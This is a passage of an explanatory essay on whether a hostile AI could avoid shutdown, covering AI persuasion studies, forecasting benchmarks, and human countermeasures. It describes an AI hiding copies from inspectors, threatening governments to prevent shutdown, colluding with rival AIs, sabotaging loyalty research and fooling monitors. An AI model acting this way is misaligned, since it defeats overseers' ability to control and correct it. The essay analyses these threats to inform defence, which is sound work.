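In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

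| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

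The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more factual claims persuaded people more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

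In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This is reassuring about slow campaigns to change public opinion, unless people talk to the AI every day, but less so about an emergency, when the AI might need to delay a decision only until the next morning.

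The study doesn't show that an AI could talk a forewarned leader out of a shutdown. The participants were paid volunteers discussing ordinary policies, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. A president would know the AI was trying to survive, and could ask advisers or refuse to speak to it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, but knowing that an AI wrote a message is very different from knowing that the AI is an enemy.

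The AI might have more success with voters or the president's staff. If its advantage is producing claims faster than anyone can check them, officials could reduce that advantage by accepting only short written statements and checking each one before replying.

### How well AIs predict events

An AI also has to predict what people will do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On 5 September, an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

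"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the results don't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the AIs are as good. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to comparing AIs that keep improving with a fixed human score.

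Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price when they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had beaten that price. The superforecasters hadn't either. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results". He nevertheless thinks AIs are now close to human performance.

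These tests mostly measure how well AIs predict whether something will happen, but a hostile AI would need to know what would happen if it made a particular offer or threat. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts thought AIs were still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions.

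A confrontation with a hostile AI would be even harder to predict. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and this one would have no precedent. The outcome might depend on a few people whose private conversations the AI had never heard, and who might deliberately do something unexpected.

### How people could make the AI's task harder

Intelligence can't replace information the AI doesn't have. The AI might have read every email a minister ever sent and still not know what she agreed with a foreign counterpart during a walk. Governments could keep their most sensitive plans on paper and discuss them away from phones and computers. But the engineers who would carry out these plans need to practise them, and secrecy would make that harder.

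People can also be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose an AI keeps a copy of itself in one of ten data centres, and inspectors have time to search three a week. If it can predict their schedule, it can keep moving the copy so that they never find it. If they draw lots each week, they have a 30% chance of finding it that week and a 76% chance of finding it within four weeks, however clever the AI is. They should use dice or paper slips, because the AI might have tampered with a computer's random number generator.

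The AI would struggle to make people believe its promises. No court could enforce them, and an AI that had won would no longer need the state it had promised to spare. It could instead give the state something in advance, perhaps a new medicine or weapon, but the state could accept this and shut the AI down anyway.

A threat meant to prevent a shutdown can provoke one. Suppose a government thinks that leaving the AI on carries a 30% chance of 100 units of harm, while shutting it down would cause 10. The AI threatens to cause another 60 if anyone tries to shut it down, and officials think there is a 50% chance that it can. The expected harm from a shutdown is now 40, so the government would do better to leave the AI on and accept an expected harm of 30. But the threat might also persuade officials that the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The expected harm from leaving the AI on would then be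 80, and they should shut it down. Threatening everyone also gives them a common enemy, so the AI would do better to threaten one country and reassure the rest.

Governments can make threats less useful by committing to a shutdown in advance. An AI has a reason to threaten a leader who could call off a shutdown. It has much less reason if data centres close automatically once independent monitors confirm an escape, and nobody can reopen them for a week. The rule can only deter an AI that knows about it, so governments should publish it even if they keep the technical details secret. But a false alarm would also close the data centres for a week.

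These precautions could also provoke an early attack. If the AI learned that a reliable shutdown system would be ready next year, it would have a reason to attack before then. People might still be better off, since they would face a weaker AI, but they would be wise to protect the new system before announcing it.

### Whether other AIs would defend humans

A hostile AI would probably not be the only powerful one. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that if a malicious person could build an evil AI, larger and better-funded groups could build "the AGI police", AIs that specialise in defeating it.

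Defending AIs would have legal access to data centres, could work with the owners of infected machines, and could draw on far more chips than an AI in hiding. Even the two pessimistic scenarios treat other AIs as a danger to the hostile one. Rival AIs are Sable's main worry, and AI monitors help to catch Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, though humans then decide to ignore the warning.

The AIs defending against a hostile AI may share its flaws. Suppose there are five leading AIs and each has a 20% chance of being hostile. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are hostile is about 0.03%. But if developers train them in similar ways and one shared flaw would make them all hostile, the chance is 20%, so having five AIs would be no safer than having one.

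The other AIs might also cooperate with the hostile one. Sable expects that an equally capable AI would want "half the winnings" for helping it against humanity. The rival AIs in *AI 2027* make such a deal, although they have different goals.

But AIs would also have trouble trusting each other's promises. In *AI 2027*, they get around this by designing a joint successor that both can check, which nobody knows how to do today. Still, OpenAI's agents cooperated without being told to when they attacked Hugging Face.

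Buterin wanted individuals to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. In *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending learns to make an AI loyal to anyone. He thought that smaller developers might eventually manage it, but too late, and that the leading AI might sabotage their work. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could tell if an AI was loyal. A government with five AIs that accused each other would need some way to decide which to believe.

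A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives the leading developer two competitors only a month behind. A commenter on the LessWrong version pointed out that the scenario assumes the US government acts competently. Competing AIs would be of little use to a government that ignored their warnings, as the committee in *AI 2027* did.

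LeCun's argument is strongest if the defenders differ from the hostile AI, for example because other developers trained them using other methods. Not all of them need to be as capable as the hostile AI. A simple monitoring program that can't make its own plans has no reason to accept a bribe, though a capable AI would find it easier to fool.
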